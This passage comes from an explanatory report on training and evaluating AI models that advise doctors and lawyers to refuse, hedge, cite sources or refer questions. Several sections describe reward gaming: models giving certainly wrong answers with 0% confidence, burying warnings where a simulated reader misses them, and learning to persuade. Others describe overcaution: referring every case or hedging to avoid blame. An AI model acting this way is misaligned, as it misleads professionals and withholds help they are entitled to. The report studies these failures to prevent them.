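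In 60 simulated consultations with actors, physicians approved 93% of the AI's messages, some of them after editing. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. But their edits improved the diagnosis in only about 7% of scenarios and made it worse in 22%. They did often add an escalation that the draft lacked. The physicians didn't know whether an AI or a clinician had prepared the case, so deference to a machine can't explain their weak editing.

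*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AMIE with 100 real patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat live, which saves no time, and never had to stop one for safety. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. In blind ratings, its treatment plans were about as safe as the clinicians' but less practical and less cost-effective. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

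An operator can also reduce review in stages. In Utah, patients can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through Doctronic, an AI service. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its rules require it. Reviewing each group separately is sensible because it gives the company error rates for each kind of case. The last stage is riskier because no clinician may see a mistake that the rules don't anticipate.

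From January to September 2026, the AI in Utah's prescription pilot completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, that the state's medical board is unconvinced and wants the pilot halted.

### Is a second model a second opinion?

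Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, tested second opinions from models on 190 difficult published cases. Each of eight models played up to five specialists, who wrote separate opinions and then reviewed a joint report for up to five rounds. By the end, the simulated specialists unanimously agreed on 97.8% of the reports.

A language model that the researchers had calibrated against physicians' ratings scored the results from 0 to 3. The joint reports scored higher than the lead specialist's own opinion on every criterion that applied to both, including how well they ranked the patient's problems (2.83 against 2.31). But their final clinical conclusions averaged only about 1.4, and fewer than half of the reports got full marks for safety. The 1.4 is rough, because the scoring model agreed least with physicians on conclusions. Still, the specialists' near-unanimity clearly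 didn't show that their conclusions were good. One model played all the specialists on each panel, and Bokov and colleagues warn that specialists played this way may make the same errors.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

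A second model may also know too little about the law to check the first. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on written answers. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct. If the litigator asks three chatbots about her statute and they agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

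In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models judging which of two replies was better were worth about two independent votes. Adding five open-weight models, which anyone can download, raised that to nearly four on one test, because the two groups shared fewer errors. But choosing a model from a different developer does not guarantee more independent errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family erred no more independently than one from the same family. The checker helped most when its errors differed most from the first model's, although that finding rests on only six combinations.

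A second model's agreement is weaker evidence when it tends to repeat the first model's mistakes. Suppose the first model gets 70 of 100 doses right. The second gives the same dose in 60 of those 70 cases and repeats the first model's mistake in 20 of the other 30. They agree on 80 doses, and 60 of those are right, so agreement raises the generalist's confidence only from 70% to 75%. If the second model had repeated only three of the mistakes, agreement would have raised it to 95%.

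Disagreement is more useful. In the first version, the models disagree on 20 doses and the first model is wrong on half of them, so those are good cases to send to a haematologist. But sending only those would miss 20 of the first model's 30 errors. A second model can help decide which questions a specialist should see, but it can't replace the specialist.

### Delay, false alarms and lost responsibility

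Specialists are scarce at night and in small hospitals, and a model that always defers to them leaves patients waiting. The deferral rule can account for this through its penalty for delay. If the penalty for waiting for the haematologist were 0.25 instead of 0.05, her total would be 0.35, higher than the model's 0.30, and the rule would favour the model. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) therefore treats the set of available experts as varying from case to case. If no specialist is available, the model should give the answer it has and mark the doubtful part, and the generalist should record that she tried to reach one.

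A more persistent problem is that people stop following the model's advice to call. A generalist who rings the haematologist ten times and hears "yes, that's fine" each time may skip the eleventh call. A hospital can watch for this by recording how often a call changes the decision. If the burden of a call is set at 0.05, calling is worthwhile only if at least one call in twenty corrects a wrong dose. The model should stop escalating any kind of question for which the rate is well below that. The rate will never be exact, because the haematologist can be wrong too, but even a rough count would expose a model that refers everything.

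Passing a question on can also leave nobody responsible for the answer. The generalist assumes the haematologist has decided. The haematologist thinks she only gave informal advice on a summary that a model wrote, and the operator's reviewer approved the message because a doctor was handling the case. Each could believe that somebody else had checked the dose.

The message should therefore make clear who is responsible at each point. The generalist keeps the decision until the haematologist explicitly accepts it, and takes it back if no reply comes by 3.15. Courts take a similar view of lawyers. In the Oregon winery case, the local counsel had to pay because of briefs he said he never wrote.

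Making a named person accountable for the decision isn't enough, though. The physicians who reviewed AMIE's drafts were accountable for every case and still seldom improved the diagnosis. A reviewer with two minutes per case and no special knowledge of the disorder would mainly be there to take the blame. For the haematologist's approval to protect the patient, the hospital has to give her the clotting results, time to read them and the freedom to reject the draft.

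## Training each behaviour, and the choice among them

A hospital gains nothing from a careful referral process if its model never refers anything. How readily a model guesses, abstains, hedges or escalates depends largely on its training, and the usual training pushes it towards guessing.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce errors even if every training document were true. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. The dose for a rare combination of conditions may be a similar kind of fact.

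Later training could remove many of these errors. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, this training favours guessing, as most benchmarks do, because even a guess with a 2% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

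*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), by the same researchers, tests a simple safeguard on four commercial models. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a point deducted for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models also lost accuracy and scored higher with the deduction.

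### Training a model to abstain

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early method, taught abstention by example. It had a model answer its training questions, then trained the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. These labels record which questions the model answered correctly before this training, so a developer has to collect them again for each new version.

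Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, put abstention into the reward instead. A right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention earns r, which they normally set to 0. Answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is more than r when p is above (1 + r)/2. Setting r to −0.5, 0 or 0.5 gives an answering threshold of 25%, 50% or 75%. The 90% threshold that suits a generalist with a haematologist on call requires an r of 0.8.

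The table shows how this worked for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a test of factual questions with search results supplied.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL, with 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

For every 100 questions, TruthRL produces about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones than the reward that treats abstention as an error. That is better for almost any user. But a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong, which is far too many for a doctor who can't check them.

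The model also guessed more than its reward justified. With r at 0, it should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, it answered 24% of the questions without search and got two-thirds of those wrong.

### Does changing the reward change the threshold?

If the formula described what models learn, a developer could choose r to suit the stakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They trained three models with each of three values of r and gave them three sets of trivia questions. The table averages the nine results for each value of r.

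| Reward for abstaining (r) | Threshold it should produce | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 55.4% | 27.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.8% | 26.9% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 55.4% | 28.1% |

The models behaved almost identically whether the reward for abstaining was high or low.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. TruthRL uses GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer with others to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread. If a group has two abstentions and two wrong answers and r is 0, the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1, which GRPO turns into +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO produces the same four numbers when r is 0.5 or −0.5. This happens in every group with only two kinds of outcome, so the size of r can matter only when the model's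 attempts at one question include a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

Terven and colleagues describe a related problem in a version that skips the division. If every attempt in a group gives an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels the change. They trained some models with a reward that depended on the threshold in the prompt. Raising that threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions these models answered by only about 2 percentage points, the same as for models whose reward ignored the threshold.

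Moon, who had found that small open models barely respond to a stated threshold, also tried to train one to respond to it. After training on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at the more lenient 30%, which was not in the training examples. A second version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but at 75% it scored no better than a model that always abstains.

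The model's learned abstention was also fragile. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question, the first version went from answering 1% of questions at the 75% threshold to answering more than 90%, and the second version showed the same weakness. A doctor could easily type that instruction. Moon had somewhat better results with a different model, so such training may still work.

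### A filter outside the model

A developer can also train the model only to answer well and let a separate filter decide which answers to release. This should be compared with abstention training carefully, because a model can reduce its errors by answering less. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right doesn't necessarily separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than a model that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might also reach 99% if it gave only its highest-confidence answers.

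Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted the filter, a probe of the model's internal activity, until it released as many answers as TruthRL gave. On average, the error rate among its released answers was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Nearly all of this advantage came from one of the three models, and TruthRL was slightly better on the other two.

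They also examined what abstention training had taught the model. About 84% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong. A filter that checked whether the original model's repeated answers agreed in meaning did just as well, at 85%. TruthRL's remaining advantage over such filters came from better answers, which ordinary accuracy training can also produce.

An operator can change a filter's threshold without retraining the model, which is a better reason for a hospital to choose one than a small average difference on trivia. A hospital could set the threshold at 90% for doses and a law firm at 50% for suggested arguments, using the same model. But someone has to recalibrate the filter for each field. Moon tuned a filter on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another, where at the 75% threshold it did worse than always abstaining.

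### A reward for honest confidence

To train hedging, a developer needs to reward the model for stating a probability that matches its chance of being right. A proper scoring rule does this. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the model states confidence q, its penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong.

If the true probability of being right is p, the average reward is

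−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Its slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward rises until q reaches p and falls after that. Honesty is therefore the best policy. Putting q = p into the formula gives the most that the model can earn:

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

This is zero both when p is 1 and when p is 0. A model that has a 70% chance of finding the right dose and honestly reports it scores −0.21. It would score higher by naming a dose that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which scores 0, the same as a dose that is certainly right.

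Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding one point for a right answer. The best average reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This always rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. The dose with a 70% chance of being right now scores 0.49, and the one that is certainly wrong still scores 0.

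The same reward also gives different scores to the three imaginary models that each got 15 of 20 dosing questions right. Model A, which stated 90% confidence for its better answers and 60% for the rest, would earn 0.585 per answer. Model B, which stated 75% every time, would earn 0.563, and the overconfident Model C would earn 0.523. A developer using this reward would favour Model A, whose hedging helps a doctor decide what to check, but only by a small margin over Model B.

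### What happens when accuracy doesn't pay

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do exploit the flaw in the first formula. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied documents. When the Brier score was the only reward, the model's accuracy never exceeded 0.03% on any of the four datasets. Accuracy was no better with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily.

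Adding one point for a right answer doesn't fix every scoring rule. If the Brier penalty counts double, the best average reward is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), where p is the answer's chance of being right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so on such questions the model gets a higher reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The same happens with the logarithmic score when p is below about 65%. The table shows accuracy on the version of HotpotQA from which the researchers removed some documents.

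| Reward | Giving up pays when p is below | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and doubled Brier score | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers and logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

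The model gave up mostly on the harder questions, sometimes writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which amounts to abstaining. A developer who wanted a 50% threshold might accept this. But on one of the mathematics sets, the third and fourth rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero even on easy problems, where training for right answers alone gave 53%. A model could also earn the same reward as for "Unknown" by writing a false dose with 0% confidence beside it, which a tired doctor might misread.

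The reward that Damani and colleagues use, correctness minus the Brier penalty, also prepares a model for every threshold at once. In a quiz with threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns nothing, so answering is worthwhile when the probability p of being right is above t. If a model that states confidence q answers every quiz with a threshold below q and abstains from the rest, we can add up its scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and double the total. The result is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Tan and colleagues prove a general version of this link. TruthRL's reward prepares a model for only one threshold, but a doctor and a lawyer with different thresholds can both use an honest probability.

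### How well confidence training works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions after removing none, one or both of the documents needed to answer each one, so the model had to learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. An AI should do much the same when it finds no dosing data on the clotting disorder.

The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points after ordinary accuracy training and 3 points with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the gap fell from 46 points to 21. That is a large improvement, but a model that gives 80% confidence and is right 59% of the time would still badly mislead a doctor.

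The reward also scores only one probability for the whole answer. The generalist needs a high probability for the claim about the kidney adjustment and a low one for the claim about the clotting disorder, so the developer would have to score each claim separately. Tan and colleagues mention earlier research that does this for each sentence, using a logarithmic score. Scoring calibration alone would again be a mistake, because the model could fill its reply with sentences that are certainly true but useless, such as "the kidneys filter the blood".

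### Training a model to stay within its sources

To train a model to give sourced partial answers, the developer has to reward each claim that its cited source supports. The grader, usually another language model, splits the reply into claims and checks whether the passage cited for each one establishes it. But a model could earn a perfect score for support by making only one safe claim, so the developer also has to reward coverage, the share of the necessary points that the reply includes.

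Suppose a lawyer has listed five points that a good reply to the litigator must cover: the statute's wording, each of the two conflicting trial decisions, the absence of an appeal ruling, and the date her client's conduct ended. The scores in the table are invented.

| Reply | Claims supported | Necessary points covered | Support × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the statute and stops | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
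| Covers everything but adds four unsupported claims | 6 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Covers four points with good sources | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |

The first and third replies score the same on support, and the second scores highest on coverage. The third scores highest when the two scores are multiplied. The developer should also give some credit if the reply names the fifth point as open, because otherwise training wouldn't reward the model for mentioning what it left out.

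The answer "I found no appeal court decision" is hard to grade unless the grader knows whether one exists. The developer can arrange this by removing documents from the library, as Damani and colleagues did. The model then earns credit for reporting the gap and loses points for supplying the missing ruling from memory, even when the ruling is real, because the litigator would have no source to check. The developer also needs cases with the ruling present, or the model could learn to report a gap every time.

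In 2022 Menick and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to back its answers with word-for-word quotations from search results. People judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions plausible and supported. This rose to 90% when the system declined the third of questions it was least sure about, so a model rewarded for citing sources still needs to decline some questions.

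The grader could make the same mistake as the dermatology physicians in the CORA study, who gave up most of their right answers when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one. That would train the model to find passages that only look like support. Developers should therefore test the grader on relevant passages that don't establish the claim, and include contrary sources among the necessary points. A reply that leaves out the second trial decision would then score lower on coverage, even if all its links were sound.

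### Charging for a specialist's time

A reward for escalation can follow the deferral rule. If the model answers, it earns 1 for a right dose and 0 for a wrong one. If it passes the question on, the specialist's dose is scored the same way, minus a penalty for the specialist's time and the delay. With the earlier figures, escalating to the haematologist earns 0.85 on average, so answering again earns more only when the model's chance of being right is above 85%.

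In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler reward. Success earns 1, an error earns 0, and a safe fallback earns a fixed amount in between. The fallback might be abstaining, undoing a change or handing the task to another model. The reward has no separate penalty for using someone's time, and the fallback earns the same amount no matter who takes over.

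They found that standard reinforcement learning can go badly wrong with this reward. In a maze task, the program could try to reach a goal or walk to an easy safe square for a reward of 0.4. Early in training it rarely reached the goal, so the safe square earned more, and the program soon chose it every time. It then had no new successes to learn from. When the safe square's reward was 0.1, the program almost never used it. A hospital model could similarly learn to refer every case to the haematologist before it had learned to dose ordinary patients.

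Arora and colleagues avoid this collapse by maximising a different quantity. With f as the fallback reward, it is

(1 − f) log(chance of success) + f log(1 − chance of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the model always has an incentive to keep trying. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model's errors fell from 79% to 9% of problems with f at 0.8, while its success rate fell by only about 3 percentage points. These figures imply that at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong, although a fallback worth 0.8 should leave at most a fifth wrong.

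The new objective may be partly responsible, because it doesn't produce a sharp threshold. If every attempt at a question has the same chance p of success, and p is below f, the objective is highest when the model attempts the question a fraction (1 − f)/(1 − p) of the time. With f at 0.8 and p at 0.4, that is one time in three. A generalist who asked three times might get two referrals and one dose that is probably wrong. A separate filter for the final decision would make the behaviour more predictable.

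The developer also has to set the penalty for a call. A hospital could decide how many calls its haematologist can take in a night, run the model on past cases, and raise the penalty until the model makes no more calls than that. The reward should also depend on the quality of the referral. One test is to show a haematologist only the model's message and see if she can answer without asking for anything else.

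### Rubrics that professionals write

Each reward so far trains one behaviour. A developer still has to teach the model which behaviour to use, or how to combine them. One way is to have professionals write a marking scheme for each question.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, with marking criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model judges whether a reply meets it. The criteria reward behaviour such as asking for missing context, handling uncertainty and adapting to the user's expertise. Later that year Scale AI's PRBench applied the same approach to law and finance. A developer can use such scores to test a model or as a reward in training.

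A rubric for the dosing question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the kidney adjustment and cites the right passage | +8 |
| Drafts a question to a haematologist | +6 |
| States that it found no dosing data on the clotting disorder | +5 |
| Asks for the patient's weight | +3 |
| Tells the doctor to consult a doctor | −4 |
| Gives a combined dose without marking the guess | −10 |

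The rubric lets one reply earn credit for a source, a hedge and a referral, so a reply with a dangerous fault can still score well. A reply that cites the kidney passage, drafts the referral, asks for the weight and then gives a guess without marking it as one earns 7 points, while a reply that only says the model found no data on the disorder earns 5. The developer could prevent this by giving no credit to a reply with a fault serious enough to injure the patient.

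Rubrics also depend on their writers having thought of the case. Physicians may write criteria for questions from patients but not for questions from a doctor who already knows most of the answer. If those criteria reward advice to see a professional in every serious case, the model will learn to give the generalist that advice too, although she is the professional a patient would be told to see.

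### Written principles

Training on written principles covers more situations. A developer can give a grader a principle, such as "separate what sources support from what you infer", ask which of two replies follows it better, and reward the one the grader picks. The developer can also have the model criticise and rewrite its own draft against the principle, then train it on the revision.

With principles, no specialist has to write a rubric for each question, and the model may apply a principle to a disorder that no rubric mentions. But principles give less control over the model's answers. Two of them can conflict, as the duty to be useful and the duty to avoid harm do in the dosing case, and the result then depends on the grader's own habits. Specialists' rubrics are probably better for frequent, dangerous questions, while principles are more useful for the many questions nobody has foreseen.

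### Rewarding the user's final decision

A reply is meant to help the professional decide well, so a developer could reward good decisions. The developer could use the same before-and-after test that measures adoption and resistance, score the professional's final choice, and subtract any penalty for the time taken.

This puts all four behaviours on one scale. Suppose the generalist would find the right dose 60% of the time alone, 62% after reading a hedged dose, and 68% after reading a sourced partial answer, while the haematologist would find it 90% of the time. If the penalty for a call is 0.05, escalation scores 0.85 and is clearly best. If the haematologist is in surgery and the penalty for waiting is 0.30, escalation scores only 0.60, and the sourced partial answer is best at 0.68. The figures are invented, but they show that no fixed ranking of the four behaviours could be right in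 both cases.

Training takes many thousands of replies, too many for real doctors to read, so developers would mostly have to simulate the user with another model. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal did something close to this in 2024 with a method called LACIE. One model answered trivia questions, and a second acted as a listener who accepted or rejected each answer. The training rewarded the first model when the listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. When people then judged the trained model's answers, they accepted 47% fewer wrong ones and about as many right ones. Most of the hedging experiments did not find this kind of selective effect.

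However, a simulated listener may read every caveat, while an accountable expert, such as a doctor on her fifteenth patient, might skip them. The model could then learn to put a vital warning in the sixth paragraph, where the doctor would miss it. A developer should at least check the simulation against a sample of real professionals, and repeat the check after training, because the model will learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

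The reward also requires the developer to know the right answer independently of the user. If the score measured the user's satisfaction, or how often she accepted the reply, the model would learn to persuade her. The litigator's question has no right answer until an appeal court rules, so the developer could use older disputes that courts have since decided, hide the rulings from the model, and score its probabilities with a proper scoring rule.

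### Graders who prefer confident prose

Much training relies on graders, human or AI, who choose the better of two replies. If they prefer the more confident reply, the model will learn to stop expressing doubt, whether or not its answers are right.

Moon compared four families of small open models before and after this kind of training. Before it, the models' confidence in their multiple-choice answers already tended to exceed their accuracy. Afterwards the gap was 9 percentage points larger on average, and accuracy had hardly changed. The comparison can't show that a preference for confident prose caused the change. Moon could undo most of the effect by rescaling the models' probabilities, but a doctor who sees only the text can't make that correction.

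Developers can reduce the problem by giving graders the correct answer before they choose between replies. They can also show graders two versions of a reply that differ only in how sure they sound. If both versions give the same wrong dose and a grader picks the more confident one, the developer should correct the grader's instructions or stop using that grader for the task.

### Models that learn to avoid blame

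A developer who punishes errors heavily enough can produce the opposite fault, a model that hedges, declines or refers the question elsewhere whenever it could be criticised. The maze program that always walked to the safe square made no errors but was useless. A model might similarly learn to attach a warning to every dose it states.

A proper scoring rule gives some protection against excessive hedging, because a model loses reward when it states 50% confidence in answers that are reliably right. The developer also needs questions the model can answer well, and should count an abstention or a needless referral on them as a failure.

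Moon found that a model trained to abstain chose which questions to answer no better than a control trained on another model's successes and failures. It had apparently learned which questions are hard for models in general, not which ones it could answer itself. Such a model might decline every question that mentions a rare disorder, even when it had found clear guidance in the drug's labelling. A developer could test for this with pairs of questions that sound equally obscure, where the model can answer only one question in each pair.

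### Stakes that differ between users

A fixed reward trains a model as if the stakes were the same for every user. Kalai and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They add that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student. Blood thinners raise a similar problem, since too much can cause bleeding and too little can allow a clot. A reward that penalises every wrong dose equally can't train the model to judge which risk matters more for a particular patient.

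Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of caution, with instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". After training, the model abstained more under the cautious instructions, on questions in medicine and history as well as in mathematics. This is more encouraging than Moon's results with numerical thresholds. A hospital could use a cautious instruction for prescribing, but it would have to measure how many doses the model still gets wrong with it.

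Where a product can estimate the stakes, keeping three jobs separate would be safer. The model gives its best answer and an honest estimate of the probability that it is right, the operator specifies how much harm an error would do and how valuable a specialist's time is, and ordinary software compares them. The operator can change a threshold when the haematologist goes off duty. A consumer chatbot has no operator who knows the ward, so the model would have to ask the doctor whether a specialist is available and judge the rest itself.

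### Calibration that fails in a new field

All of this depends on the probability being right, but it is least reliable where the generalist needs it. Even after the training by Damani and colleagues, a 21-point gap remained on unfamiliar questions, and no hospital has had enough patients like hers to correct it.

Developers can train on a wider range of fields and hold some back for testing. For a rare case, they could also tie the model's confidence to whether the search returned any study of the disorder. The software can verify this, and it is more concrete than the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. If the search returned no studies, the product could block a combined dose whatever confidence the model states, give the labelled adjustment for the kidneys, and send the rest of the question to the haematologist.

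## Designing user studies that could tell which behaviour works

A developer can train a model to refuse, hedge, cite sources or refer a question to someone else, but nobody has yet shown which of these would help the generalist most. To settle this, a study would have to show that professionals make better decisions with one behaviour than with another, on questions near the limit of the model's competence and without taking unacceptably long.

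### Why accuracy and satisfaction are not enough

An accurate model doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

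Satisfaction can also mislead in a different way. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 84 doctors to diagnose five rare-disease cases using either internet search alone or search plus RaDaR, a model trained for this task. Among the 76 who finished, doctors with RaDaR got 49% of diagnoses right, compared with 28% for those with search alone. Unsurprisingly, the doctors with RaDaR also rated their help more highly.

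But when doctors with RaDaR were wrong, they reported high confidence 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. Even though they made fewer mistakes overall, the published percentages imply that 60 of their 180 diagnoses were both wrong and confident, compared with 39 of 200 in the other group. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has little reason to consult anyone, and neither a satisfaction survey nor an accuracy score would reveal the problem.

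### What the existing trials measured

A follow-up to the first GPT-4 trial shows how much a trial's results depend on the scoring. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors answered questions about what to do next for five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. The marking scheme rewarded good actions but didn't penalise bad ones, so a doctor who copied a long list from GPT-4 would lose nothing for a harmful item on it. The researchers rated harm separately and found no improvement, since 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 could have caused severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the others.

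In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two ways of working with a customised GPT-4. Some of the 70 doctors saw its opinion before forming their own. The others answered first, pasted their answers in and then saw its opinion. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary references. The researchers sized the trial to detect a 10-point difference between the two orders, so this smaller difference can't show which is better overall.

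The 75% also comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's opinion. Some of their improvement may have come just from looking at the case again. In 8% of cases, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they used the AI, but the trial did not report how often the AI's advice was wrong in those cases.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) looked at wrong advice separately. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. Doctors could give up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 75% of assisted consultations and 62% of unassisted ones. Assisted consultations took 11% longer.

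The assistant also ran in the consultations without help, hidden from the doctors, which provided a baseline. When its main suggestion was wrong, 57% of the doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis, but so did 40% of those who couldn't. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the harm from showing the suggestion than the 57% figure, and it was not statistically significant. The doctors rated their satisfaction with the assistant 4.5 out of 5.

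The table shows what each trial recorded.

| Trial | What it compared | Own answer recorded first? | Wrong AI answers analysed separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 with usual references, usual references alone | No | No |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | The same, for treatment decisions | No | No |
| Everett and colleagues | AI opinion first, AI opinion second | In one group | No |
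| Chen and colleagues | RaDaR with internet search, internet search alone | Yes | No |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Visible suggestions, no suggestions | No | Yes |

None of these trials compared refusing, hedging, citing sources and escalating with one another. The CORA study recorded first answers and analysed wrong advice, but every physician in it saw sources.

Lawyers have taken part in far fewer experiments. In 2025 Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had law students do six legal tasks with a reasoning model, with a research tool that searches legal sources, or without AI. Both tools generally improved the students' work. Students using the reasoning model included some invented material, while those using the research tool included about as much as students without AI. This study comes closest to comparing plain and sourced answers in law, but the two tools differed in much more than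 their sources.

Results from doctors may not carry over to lawyers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested ways of presenting an AI's answer on several tasks. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people recovered best from the AI's mistakes when they saw a written explanation. On visual puzzles called RAVEN, they recovered worst with an explanation, although the differences were not statistically significant. A study of the litigator's problem therefore needs lawyers and legal questions.

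### A study that compares the four behaviours

A better study could work like this:

1. The researchers run the model on a large set of past cases with agreed answers, and choose difficult ones where they know whether it was right or wrong.
2. The model writes a refusal, a hedged answer, a sourced partial answer and a referral for each case.
3. A professional answers each case alone and states how confident she is.
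4. She then sees the model's reply. The software has assigned her at random to one of the four behaviours, and she sees only that one throughout.
5. She gives her final answer, while the software records her time and what she checked.

Each professional should see only one behaviour because a hedge on one answer can change how she reads the next, as the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues suggested.

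The model should place its own hedges, without access to the answer key. If the researchers place them, they will be testing a model whose hedges fall exactly where it is wrong. They should also hide the professional's first answer from the model. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently, but it still seems to have copied the doctors' answers. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had gone first. If the model copied in the new study, the researchers could not tell whether the professional had resisted a wrong answer or the model had repeated hers.

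Recording a participant's first answer lets researchers calculate adoption and resistance, but it also changes her behaviour. A generalist at three in the morning may well ask the model before she has any dose in mind, and someone who has written down an answer may defend it. Researchers can measure this effect by letting some participants see the reply straight away and comparing the quality of the two groups' final decisions.

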